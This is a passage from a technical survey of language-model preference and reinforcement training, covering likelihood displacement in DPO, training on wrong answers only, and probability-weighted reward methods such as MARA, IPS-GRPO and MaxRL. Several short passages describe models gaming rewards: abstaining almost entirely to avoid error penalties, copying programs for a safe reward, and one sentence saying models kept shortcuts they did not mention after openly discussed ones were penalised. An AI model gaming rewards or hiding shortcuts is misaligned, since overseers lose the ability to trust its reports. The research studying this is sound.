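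Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They ran DPO on fixed datasets and tracked the likelihood of responses to 500 of the training prompts. Preferred responses, rejected responses and rephrasings of both all became less likely. The probability moved to the tokens that were already most likely at each position, whose total log likelihood rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. These tokens need not form a good answer, and the researchers suggest that the shift may explain why some models repeat themselves after preference training.

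### When the preferred response falls too

DPO's loss allows the probability of preferred responses to fall during training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and reproduced it in a very simple setting. In each run, they used DPO to train a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with single-token answers. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

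| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", and variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and variants of "sure" |

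The largest of these drops in probability was harmless, because Llama only changed the capitalization or spacing of its "Yes". The drops from training to prefer "No" over "Never" were more serious, because some of the probability moved to the opposite answer.

This can happen because a model computes each token's logit as the inner product of a context vector and a token vector. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". In an invented example, the first coordinate measures how negative a word is and the second how common it is, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, 0) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). The difference is (−1, 1), and a step in that direction changes the logits by −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains the most because subtracting the vectors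 cancels the negativity that "No" and "Never" share and leaves only their differences. Training also changes the token vectors in ways that favour "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, a judge model marked which were refusals, and DPO trained the model to prefer refusals. The refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Both models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose which one to prefer. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered the probability of the preferred one, much as pushing down "Never" also pushed down "No".

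To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To compute it, they sum the model's context vectors over all positions in each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They tested the score by training on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. On UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, training on higher-scoring groups always reduced the probability of the preferred responses more, while training on the lowest-scoring group increased it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier researchers had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the reductions.

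In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores stopped the fall and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term that reinforces the preferred responses also stopped the fall, but raised refusal rates less. Filtering by score mostly removed pairs in which both responses were refusals or both were harmful. Keeping only pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer might therefore achieve much the same result without any score, at least for tasks whose responses fall into two clear classes.

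### The dispute over squeezing

Razin and colleagues reject squeezing as a full explanation of likelihood displacement. The reason is easiest to see with free logits. A DPO step adds an upward push on the preferred response to the downward push on the rejected one, and their effects on every other logit cancel. For the pair A over C, A's logit rises, C's falls by the same amount, and B's does not move. The log probability of a preferred response w then changes by that amount multiplied by

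1 − π(w) + π(l),

where l is the rejected response. This is never negative. B can still lose probability to A when it is in neither position, but a preferred response cannot fall. Razin and colleagues prove the same for the linear model that Ren and Sutherland analysed, in which the context vector stays fixed.

The cancellation happens only when the model predicts both tokens from the same context. Once two long responses diverge, their later tokens have different contexts, and training only pushes down the tokens in the rejected response's contexts. Squeezing could therefore contribute to displacement in ordinary DPO, but it can't explain the single-token results, where both answers have the same context. Explaining those results requires a context vector that changes during training.

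The similarity score has the opposite gap. It does not directly account for how likely the rejected response was, because Razin and colleagues derived it by replacing coefficients that depend on the model's token probabilities with 1. Results from Ren and Sutherland's proposed remedy suggest that this likelihood matters. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, so the later penalties fell on more probable text. This model was slightly worse than the ordinary one before DPO, but after four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its responses 69% of the time and Claude 60%. Other responses also lost probability more slowly. The extra fine-tuning changed the model's internal vectors too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of probability, but the results are hard to explain by similarity alone.

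The two accounts are compatible in principle. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives a condition for agents trained with GRPO that includes both factors. Under this condition, wrong responses do the most damage to right ones when the model considers the wrong responses unlikely or represents them in nearly the same way as the right ones. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats squeezing and displacement as a single effect and attributes it to negative updates growing quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply. But they differ, since squeezing describes where a penalty sends probability, while displacement describes a fall in the preferred response's probability, whatever the cause.

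### Why the source of the pairs matters

DPO's weighting doesn't depend on how probable a pair's responses are, so at the start of training a rejected response with a probability of 0.0001 gets the same push as one with a probability of 0.3. Fixed datasets often contain text written by people or other models, so many of their rejected responses are improbable under the model being trained. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, finds squeezing precisely when the rejected response is an "easy negative". DPO reduces its push on such a pair as the gap between the two responses widens, but often not by enough.

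Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO raises the probability of a response when its true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the current model implies, and lowers it when the true chance is lower. For the same error in the model's estimate, the size of the change is proportional to how often the response appears in the data.

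Under the theorem, the probabilities of responses outside the data don't change, which can't be exactly right for a softmax. If the data contain only A and C, raising the probability of A can still lower that of B. Kim and colleagues saw such interactions in experiments. Training on one pair raised the probability of the preferred response and of another response with a similar meaning. When they trained on many pairs, the probabilities of many preferred responses fell, which they attribute partly to such similarities.

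Kim and colleagues also show that DPO's loss leaves much of the policy undetermined. If the data contain only A and C, the loss depends on the ratio between their probabilities, so halving both would leave it unchanged, and the freed 0.45 of probability could go to B or to nonsense. They recommend online DPO, which samples new pairs from the latest policy in each round and makes that policy the new reference. Better responses then appear in the data more often, which strengthens their updates. They prove that online DPO converges in a simplified model and report supporting experiments.

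Sampling from the model is not enough, however. The refusal pairs that lowered Llama's refusal rate were the model's own responses, but in most pairs the two responses were too similar to teach the intended distinction. Responses need to be probable enough to avoid squeezing, and different enough from each other that training doesn't push down what they have in common.

Weighted Preference Optimization, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, reweights existing pairs instead of collecting new data. It multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that depends on how probable both responses are under the current policy, so a pair the model would almost never produce counts for less. The weight uses each response's average probability per token. If it used whole-response probabilities, the pair A over C would count six times as much as B over C, and common responses would regain their full advantage.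 For two responses of 200 tokens, a sixfold difference in total probability changes the per-token average by less than 1%, so the method mainly gives less weight to text that is unusual throughout and does little to favour A over B.

Protecting the preferred responses does not necessarily protect other skills. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a form of DPO that included a supervised term for the preferred responses. The probability of those responses stayed almost constant, and over 96% of the growth in the preference gap came from pushing down rejected ones. Across eight runs, accuracy at extracting fields from financial filings fell by 0.55 points, but accuracy at choosing a category for a request fell by 30 points. Yuan does not attribute the damage to pushing down rejected responses, because every run included the supervised term and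 the training data also rewarded a different format. Most of the preferred responses were long analyses, while the category task required a bare label.

### Training on mistakes alone

The best evidence that penalties can help comes from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025). They trained models on 7,500 math problems, sampling eight answers to each, and updated some models only on right answers and others only on wrong ones. The table shows pass@1 and pass@256 percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three test sets. The model in the last row was trained on both kinds of answer, with right answers given a tenth of the weight of wrong ones.

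| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both, right answers × 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

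Training only on penalties for wrong answers produced nearly all of GRPO's gain in pass@1 and did not lower pass@256. The AIME results are less impressive than they look, because a 6.6-point gap is only two of the test's 30 problems. The contrast is clearest on the much larger MATH set, where training only on right answers cut pass@256 by 5.7 points.

Zhu and colleagues explain their result with the same formula that explains squeezing. Penalizing a wrong token raises the probabilities of the other tokens in proportion to their current values. They describe this as guidance from the model's prior knowledge. The squeezing that Ren and Sutherland warn about therefore helps when the most likely alternative is right. Zhu and colleagues chose Qwen models partly because those models already reason well, so the alternatives were often good.

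This doesn't explain why penalising wrong answers did better than rewarding right ones. The probabilities of right and wrong answers sum to 1, so minimising the total for wrong answers is the same as maximising the total for right ones. The exact gradients for the two goals would be identical, apart from the effect of dividing by response length. In the three-response example, both would give B the same small upward push as the ordinary policy gradient.

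The difference must therefore come from how real training approximates those gradients, and the most likely cause is sampling. When training uses only right answers, B gets its small upward push only if the model samples B. If B never appears, the many copies of A push B's logit down by 0.06. When training uses only wrong answers, each copy of C pushes B's logit up slightly whether or not B appears, for an average of 0.03. B's probability initially falls in both cases, but eight times as fast when training uses only right answers.

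Training on right answers also continues after the model stops making mistakes. Zhu and colleagues gave each right answer a raw reward of 1 with no baseline, so training kept reinforcing whichever right answers the model happened to sample. Wang and colleagues' route-finding models lost variety for the same reason. Penalties stop when the model samples no wrong answers, and the penalty-only model's entropy stayed close to its original level. GRPO falls between these two methods because its baseline removes the update when every answer in a group is right.

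Zhu and colleagues report that performance fell noticeably after hundreds of updates that only penalized wrong answers, but not when training also rewarded right answers at a tenth of the usual weight.

### What decides whether penalties work

In later experiments, the result depended heavily on the model. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three starting models. Penalties alone improved Qwen2.5-7B-Math, but less than using both penalties and rewards. With penalties alone, Qwen3-8B-Base did not improve steadily and eventually produced garbled text. The third model, which had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, got worse with either penalties or rewards alone and improved consistently only when training used both.

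Whether variety survives depends partly on how likely the penalised tokens are. Tang and colleagues found that stronger penalties on likely tokens raised entropy, while stronger penalties on unlikely tokens lowered it. In the three-response example, entropy starts at 0.90. Penalising C, an unlikely response, reduces it to 0.62, but if A, a likely response, were the mistake, an equally strong penalty on A would raise it to 0.98. On-policy sampling makes likely mistakes more common in the data, but a long sampled answer still contains some unlikely tokens, and GRPO gives them the same advantage as the rest of the answer.

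Penalizing a mistake the model is nearly certain of has little effect. A penalty that lowers the logit of a token with probability 0.5 by 0.5 lowers the logit of a token with probability 0.99 by only 0.01. Zhu and colleagues consider this a benefit because wrong answers also contain grammar and notation that the model should keep. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) treats it as a drawback on problems the model has never solved, because penalizing every wrong answer equally wastes effort on confident errors that barely change.

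Adding wrong answers to a group of responses can help when the group's rewards no longer differ, because the group would otherwise provide no training signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) did this and used ordinary GRPO for the other groups. Average scores rose by 1.81 to 3.09 points, depending on how much of the training data fell into such groups, although a few individual results were slightly worse.

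Right and wrong answers also share much of their text, including notation, sentence structure and early steps. *ResRL* (2026) identifies interference between their gradients as a weakness of penalty-based training. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that right answers often gain very little probability under GRPO, or lose some, and calls this lazy likelihood displacement.

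Whether this displacement is harmful depends partly on the measure, since it can reduce single-answer accuracy but help a model that gets many attempts. In *Token Hidden Reward*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) estimated how much training on each token would raise or lower the probability of the right answers in its group. Both right and wrong answers contained tokens of each kind, and training on only the small share with large effects worked about as well as training on all of them. Giving more weight to tokens that raised the probability of the sampled right answers improved accuracy when the model always chose its most likely token. Pass@k improved when the tokens that lowered this probability got more weight, because more probability remained for other solutions.

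It is less clear which wrong answers make the best training examples. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, and cites an earlier finding that models learn much more from near misses than from random errors. Near misses should cause less squeezing because they are probable, but more displacement because they resemble right answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) offers a way around this conflict by checking each wrong answer before the update and leaving out only the tokens that would make right answers less likely.

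A penalty can also remove mistakes but leave a worse model, if the model has an easier way to avoid the penalty than answering correctly. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) penalised errors in a model that could decline to answer. By the tenth step, the median probability of answering was below 1% in all three runs, although the model was still about 95% correct when forced to answer. Once it stopped answering, the reward gradient was zero and the KL penalty's gradient was almost zero, so training did not make it start answering again. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) found a similar problem in training meant to shorten reasoning. Penalising the length of wrong answers eventually made reasoning and accuracy collapse, even when the penalty was a thirtieth of the strength used for right answers. Penalising the length of only right answers did not. GRPO probably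 amplified the weak penalty by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, since rewards in a group of wrong answers differ only because of length.

The behaviour that remains after a penalty may also be harder to detect. Google reported in October 2026 that penalising shortcuts a model openly discussed did not remove the ones it did not mention.

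## Methods that weight rewards by response probability

Penalizing a bad response can leave the probabilities of the good ones as unequal as before, or more so. Several methods therefore change how much credit good responses get. Some give more credit to rare correct answers within a single prompt, which raises B's probability relative to A's. Others give more weight to prompts the model seldom answers correctly. The latter can raise pass@k without narrowing the gap between the probabilities of A and B.

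### Equal shares above a threshold

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the reward correction from GX-Chen and colleagues, gives a rare good response exactly the extra reward it needs to match a common one under a KL penalty. The developer picks a threshold for a good response. Among the sampled responses that reach it, the algorithm takes the one most probable under the reference model as the anchor, z. Every response y that reaches the threshold then gets the reward

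r(z) + β log( πref(z) / πref(y) ),

and responses below the threshold keep the reward they had.

In the three-response example at β = 0.1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × log 6, or about 1.18. The target distribution now gives A and B 50% each, and C about 0.001%. For a good response, the sum of the bonus and the KL penalty depends on the response's probability under the current policy but not under the reference model. MARA therefore works like an entropy bonus that applies only to good responses.

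The correction changes the target but doesn't remove the effect of sampling. At the start of training, B's logit rises at a rate of 0.046, up from 0.03 without the bonus, but A's still rises at 0.169, so B gains a little probability while A gains much more. The equal split comes later, once the KL penalty has grown large enough to limit A's growth.

MARA preserved both answers in most runs of the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, but its results on open-ended chat were more modest. GX-Chen and colleagues scored the Qwen3-1.7B chat models with a second reward model, on prompts chosen to allow varied answers. The chat task had no natural reward threshold for MARA, so they set it at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. RLOO in the table is like GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

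| | Score from second reward model | N-gram variety | Distinct answers in ten | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Embedding distance, the measure closest to variety of meaning, did not improve. The count of distinct answers rose from 3.96 to 4.14, but its standard error is about 0.25, so the rise could easily be chance. Only the forward KL version has a noticeable lead, while the proof that MARA's target gives equal shares is for the reverse KL version.

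The researchers also tested MARA on drug discovery, where a small language model writes molecules as strings of characters. The reward combines how well a molecule is predicted to bind to a protein, how drug-like it is and whether chemists could make it. Each method had 10,000 reward evaluations to find as many different high-scoring molecules as possible. On two versions of the task and at two score thresholds, MARA found between 4% and 12% more of these molecules on average than REINVENT, a standard reinforcement learning method for this task. Measures of structural diversity were about the same for both methods.

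Those results all used one value of sigma, a REINVENT setting that controls how heavily reward is weighted relative to the pretrained model. At two other values, MARA found more molecules in only five of eight comparisons, and REINVENT's best result on the hardest combination of task and threshold was higher than MARA's best (1,488 against 1,404). MARA probably helps a little here, but the choice of sigma matters about as much.

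### Shares in proportion to reward

Sinha and colleagues remove the effect of sampling directly by dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome. A outnumbers B by six to one, but each copy of A now earns a sixth as much as each copy of B. With free logits and exact gradients, the logit of outcome i changes at the rate

rᵢ − pᵢ × (sum of all outcomes' rewards),

so the reward term no longer carries a factor of pᵢ. If no reward is negative, the policy converges to probabilities proportional to reward. The table shows how quickly this acts on the three-response example, compared with ordinary training and MARA.

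| | Initial push on A | Initial push on B | Initial push on C | A to B in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient, β = 0.1 | +0.18 | +0.03 | −0.21 | 6 to 1 |
| MARA, β = 0.1 | +0.17 | +0.05 | −0.22 | 1 to 1 |
| Inverse probability scaling | −0.20 | +0.80 | −0.60 | 1 to 1 |

Inverse probability scaling pushes A down from the start, even though A is correct, because A already has more than its half share.

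The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates an outcome's probability by how often it appears in the sampled group. Suppose a group of eight contains five copies of A, one of B and two of C. Each A earns 1 divided by 5/8, or 1.6, B earns 8, and each C earns 0. The group mean is 2, so the advantages before division by the standard deviation are −0.4 for each A, +6 for B and −2 for each C. IPS-GRPO also produces an update from a group with seven copies of A and one of B, whereas ordinary GRPO would not.

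The first test used a grid in which an agent's reward depends on where it stops. In two dimensions, GRPO settled on one of the grid's four equally good regions, while IPS-GRPO covered all four and reduced the distance to the reward-proportional target from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, with sixteen such regions, the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037. On the grid with 35 paths to one endpoint and 7 to the other, IPS-GRPO reached both endpoints about equally often. It still settled on a few paths to each endpoint because it counted endpoints rather than paths.

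The largest gains came on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a language model must produce every hypothesis consistent with some evidence. The answer sets are small enough to list in full. After training Gemma-3 4B on each task, Sinha and colleagues measured the share of valid answers its samples covered. The model produced 44% of the valid causal graphs when trained with IPS-GRPO, against 16% with GRPO. For three-dimensional block structures the figures were 90% and 32%, and for Boolean expressions 61% and 10%. FlowRL, an earlier method that also trains a model toward a target built from the rewards, did worse than GRPO on two of the three tasks.

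IPS-GRPO also found more high-scoring molecules than REINVENT. On the easier task, it found 7,371 molecules scoring above 0.80 and 1,580 above 0.85, while REINVENT found 5,695 and 418. On the harder task, with 5,000 evaluations, it found 1,478 above 0.80, while REINVENT found about one. However, IPS-GRPO replaced REINVENT's whole learning algorithm, and the comparison had no run with ordinary GRPO, so some of the gain may not come from dividing by frequency. The figures also can't be compared with MARA's, because the two papers used different proteins and combined the parts of the reward differently.

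### Extra credit for improbable proofs

Theorem proving is a good setting for rewarding rare answers, because a proof assistant such as Lean accepts only valid proofs. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a 2024 prover from DeepSeek on about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO improved the prover's success rate when it had up to 16 attempts, but with hundreds of attempts it did worse than it had before the training.

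To see why, they ranked the correct proofs in each group from most to least probable and checked which ones had become more probable by the end of training. GRPO had usually raised the likely proofs and almost never the least likely ones. Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, ranks all the responses in a group of G by probability and gives a correct proof at rank j (with rank 1 the most probable) a reward of

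1 − 0.25 × (G − j)/G.

In a group of 32, the reward for a correct proof ranges from about 0.76 for the most probable to 1 for the least probable. Wrong proofs still get 0.

This change, combined with a KL penalty five times as strong, substantially raised pass@k at large k but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. The stronger penalty alone stopped pass@k from deteriorating but did not raise it much above the untrained model's. He and colleagues also found that taking two optimisation steps on each batch helps rare proofs without changing the rewards. The first step often pushes the likely proofs to the clipping limit, so the second acts mainly on the others. The table shows how many training theorems each method solved in 32 attempts during a single pass through the data.

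| Method | Theorems solved, of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Stronger KL penalty, two steps per batch | 8,008 |
| Stronger KL penalty, unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Stronger KL penalty, both changes | 8,065 |

The second step does nearly as well as the unlikeliness reward, but it makes each batch take over a third longer. In a larger run with both changes, the prover solved 88.8% of held-out theorems in 128 attempts, up from 83.1% before training. DeepSeek's reinforcement-trained version of the prover solved 87.5%. On the standard miniF2F test, DeepSeek's version scored slightly higher, at 51.2% compared with 50.6%.

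Correctness doesn't always determine the direction of each update, although He and colleagues say it does because they skip groups whose proofs are all right or all wrong. If 31 of 32 proofs are correct and the wrong one is the least probable, the group's mean reward is 0.848, and the twelve most probable correct proofs score below it. Training would make all twelve less likely. The method may need this to restore balance, but it discourages the model's most reliable proofs on problems it has nearly solved.

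### Two ways of balancing a group

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, redistributes GRPO's total positive advantage, giving more to underrepresented correct answers and less to dominant ones. Its target gives every correct answer the same probability and wrong answers none. Lochab and colleagues justify this target on the grounds that some correct answers might stop working after training. If either of two correct answers might fail, an even split guarantees a 50% success rate, whereas a 6-to-1 split guarantees only 14%. An even split is also the best choice under a weak entropy bonus, but a bonus on the whole distribution can also raise the probability of wrong answers, so UCPO applies its penalty only among correct answers.

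In tests on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, UCPO improved pass@k on mathematics and kept single-attempt accuracy competitive. The largest gain was 10 percentage points, or three of the 30 problems, on AIME 2024 with 64 attempts per problem. The equations in correct answers were up to 45% more varied.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* presents Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which adds a second term to GRPO's loss instead of changing the rewards. For each group of responses, DMPO computes a target share for every response, proportional to exp(reward/α), and penalises the squared difference between those shares and the policy's. On hard optimisation problems, such as planning short routes, its solutions reached 43.9% of the reference quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. When the problems were presented as images, the figures were 43.1% and 38.4%. These scores measure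 the quality of solutions, not their variety, so they are better evidence that the method works than that the paper's explanation for it is correct.

That explanation is incomplete because DMPO calculates the policy's shares from each response's average log probability per token. If A and B are both 200 tokens long, a sixfold difference in probability becomes shares of 50.2% and 49.8%, which already look balanced. The target also gives each sample its own share, so six copies of A together get six times the share of one copy of B. DMPO may keep training from concentrating on the first good solution it finds, but it can do almost nothing to make A and B equally likely.

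### More weight for hard questions

Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning (MaxRL) gives more weight to questions the model rarely answers correctly. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, ordinary training with a reward of 1 or 0 maximises the average of p over all questions. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, instead maximise the average of log p, as supervised training would. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2% then improves the objective as much as raising one from 50% to 100%. The gradient for each question is the ordinary gradient divided by p.

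The logarithm also has a useful expansion:

log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ].

The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the gradient of log p is the sum of the pass@k gradients over all k, each weighted by 1/k. Ordinary training keeps only the first term, the gradient of pass@1. A group of N samples can't estimate every term, but the practical version of MaxRL gives an unbiased estimate of the first N − 1. Larger groups therefore add terms to the objective, as well as making the updates less noisy.

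In code, the only change is to divide each advantage by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. For a group of eight answers, the factor that multiplies the difference between the mean gradients of correct and incorrect answers becomes the following.

| Correct answers in the group | No division | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
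| 7 of 8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

GRPO treats a group with one success and a group with seven alike, while MaxRL gives the first seven times as much weight.

MaxRL weights A and B equally. With exact gradients, dividing by the mean reward changes only how fast the model trains on a question, as GRPO's division does. On a question the model already answers well, smaller updates may slow the drift between A and B. Any other gain in pass@k must come from solving more questions or from updates on other questions, which change the same parameters.

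Those gains were large in small-scale tests. Tajwar and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model on a supply of new mazes. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, MaxRL improved more slowly than the other methods at first but overtook them after about 30 passes through the data. On the mazes, it also scored 92.2% on pass@16, compared with 76.7% for a method that optimises pass@16 directly. If the benefit came only from a better objective, the direct method should have scored higher on pass@16. MaxRL's heavier weight on hard questions probably also makes training more effective, because the model keeps solving more of them often enough to learn from.

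The largest runs trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 1,000 steps, with 16 attempts per question. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four mathematics tests. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the untrained model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. If correct answers could be recognised perfectly, GRPO would need 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to get the same result.

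Tajwar and colleagues then sampled 4,096 answers to each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems from the 4-billion-parameter models. The untrained model and the GRPO model each solved 23 problems at least once. The MaxRL model solved 27, including every problem that either of the others solved and three that neither did. It answered those three correctly 15 times in 12,288 attempts, or about once in 820. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would succeed at nearly the same rate. However, the other two models had the same number of attempts and never solved these problems, which is evidence against luck being the full explanation. The MaxRL model's correct solutions were also unusually improbable under both of the other models, though this doesn't show that the reasoning in them was valid. The result is good evidence that MaxRL solves more problems with the same number of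 samples, but weaker evidence that it taught the model to solve those three.

F-GRPO, which Plyusov and colleagues proposed alongside their analysis of group size, addresses the same imbalance. According to Lochab and colleagues, Plyusov and colleagues found that easy prompts concentrate probability on a few correct answers most strongly, and scaled down the updates from those prompts. They adapted focal weights, which usually multiply an update by a power of the failure rate. With a power of 1, a question the model gets right 90% of the time would keep a tenth of its update, and one it gets right 10% of the time would keep nine tenths. This protects B where the model already does well, whereas MaxRL mainly speeds up learning where the model does badly.

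### Rare high scores on a continuous scale

MaxRL needs rewards of 1 or 0. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends it to graded rewards by treating every possible score as a pass mark. The method, TailRL, maximises the log probability that a response exceeds a mark, averaged over all marks between 0 and 1. At each mark, the algorithm divides one unit of credit equally among the sampled responses that exceed it.

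Suppose four responses have rewards of 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1. Three of them exceed every mark below 0.4, so each gets 0.4/3, or 0.13. Only the best exceeds the marks from 0.4 to 1, so it also gets the remaining 0.6, for a total of 0.73. After subtracting the group average of 0.25, the two mediocre responses have advantages of −0.12 and the best has +0.48. Their ordinary advantages would be −0.05 and +0.55. TailRL therefore penalizes mediocre responses more, relative to how much it reinforces the best one.

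This mattered most when training offered an easy way to get a moderate reward. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite slow programs to run faster. The reward for a correct program was its speedup, so copying the original gave a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of the rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original. Over 98% of their programs were correct, but the best of 1,024 attempts was on average no faster than the original. The model trained with TailRL wrote incorrect programs more often, but its average reward was 2.92, and the best of its 1,024 attempts ran on average 7.7 times as fast as the original.

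TailRL achieved a higher average reward than GRPO and RLOO, even though those methods were meant to maximise it. GRPO and RLOO fell short because they made risky improvements too rare to find before training had learned how much they were worth, not because safe copies had a higher average reward. The theorem of Huang, Jiang and colleagues describes the same kind of failure, in which the best responses lose probability to inferior ones.

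TailRL's other results follow the same pattern. In a maze task, it learned when starting from models that found a shortest path only about once in 10,000 attempts. GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably from that starting point, and TailRL's advantage shrank as the starting models improved. In a task that required clicking the right part of a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate on the first attempt. But TailRL needed eight attempts with a 3-billion-parameter model, and four with a 7-billion-parameter one, to match RLOO's results with 1,024 attempts.

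### Noise and the counting of outcomes

IPS-GRPO divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group, which magnifies noise when the frequency is small. In a group of 64, it multiplies the reward of an outcome that appears once by 64, and whether that outcome appears at all is mostly luck. Sinha and colleagues limit this noise by treating any frequency below a floor as equal to the floor. They describe the choice of floor and group size as a trade-off between noise and bias, but their results on the causal graphs don't follow a smooth curve. The table gives the share of valid graphs the model found.

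| Group size | Floor 0.01 | Floor 0.1 | Floor 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| 8 | 27.5% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| 16 | 41.0% | 33.1% | 43.9% |
| 32 | 32.1% | 35.3% | 25.6% |
| 64 | 36.5% | 39.1% | 42.2% |

The headline figure of 44% comes from the best of these settings. Groups of four barely improved on GRPO's 16%, and no simple rule predicts which of the larger groups will do well. Still, every setting beat GRPO, so the benefit looks real.

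MaxRL also gives rare successes more weight, but its updates became steadily less noisy relative to their average as groups grew, much like those of GRPO and RLOO. It gives a single success in a group of 16 a factor of 0.94, which is about four times GRPO's but far milder than multiplying a reward by 64.

Weighting rewards by response probability doesn't help an outcome that is missing from the sampled group. When an outcome does appear, IPS-GRPO gives its copies the same total credit however many there are, so the expected credit depends on the chance that the outcome appears at least once. For a response with a probability of 0.001, that chance is 0.8% in a group of eight. The claimed independence from sampling therefore holds only for outcomes common enough to appear in most groups.

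Counting outcomes also requires a rule for when two responses are the same. HypoSpace's graphs and expressions have standard forms that a program can compare, and maths answers have a final number, although different solutions can share it. Essays and conversations have no standard form or final answer to compare. If the algorithm counts every text as a separate outcome, each of eight sampled responses has a frequency of one eighth, and dividing by that frequency multiplies every reward by eight. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then cancels this factor, so IPS-GRPO becomes ordinary GRPO.

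MARA and the unlikeliness reward avoid counting by using the probability of the exact text, which causes different problems. MARA's target gives equally good texts equal probability, so if solution A has ten times as many good wordings as solution B, A becomes ten times as likely. Longer texts also tend to be less probable, so both methods can reward length. MARA's bonus can also be large. If two 200-token responses differ by 0.1 in average log probability per token, their total log probabilities differ by 20. At β = 0.001 the bonus is a harmless 0.02, but at β = 0.1 it is 2, twice the reward for a correct answer.

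### Mediocre responses and reward errors

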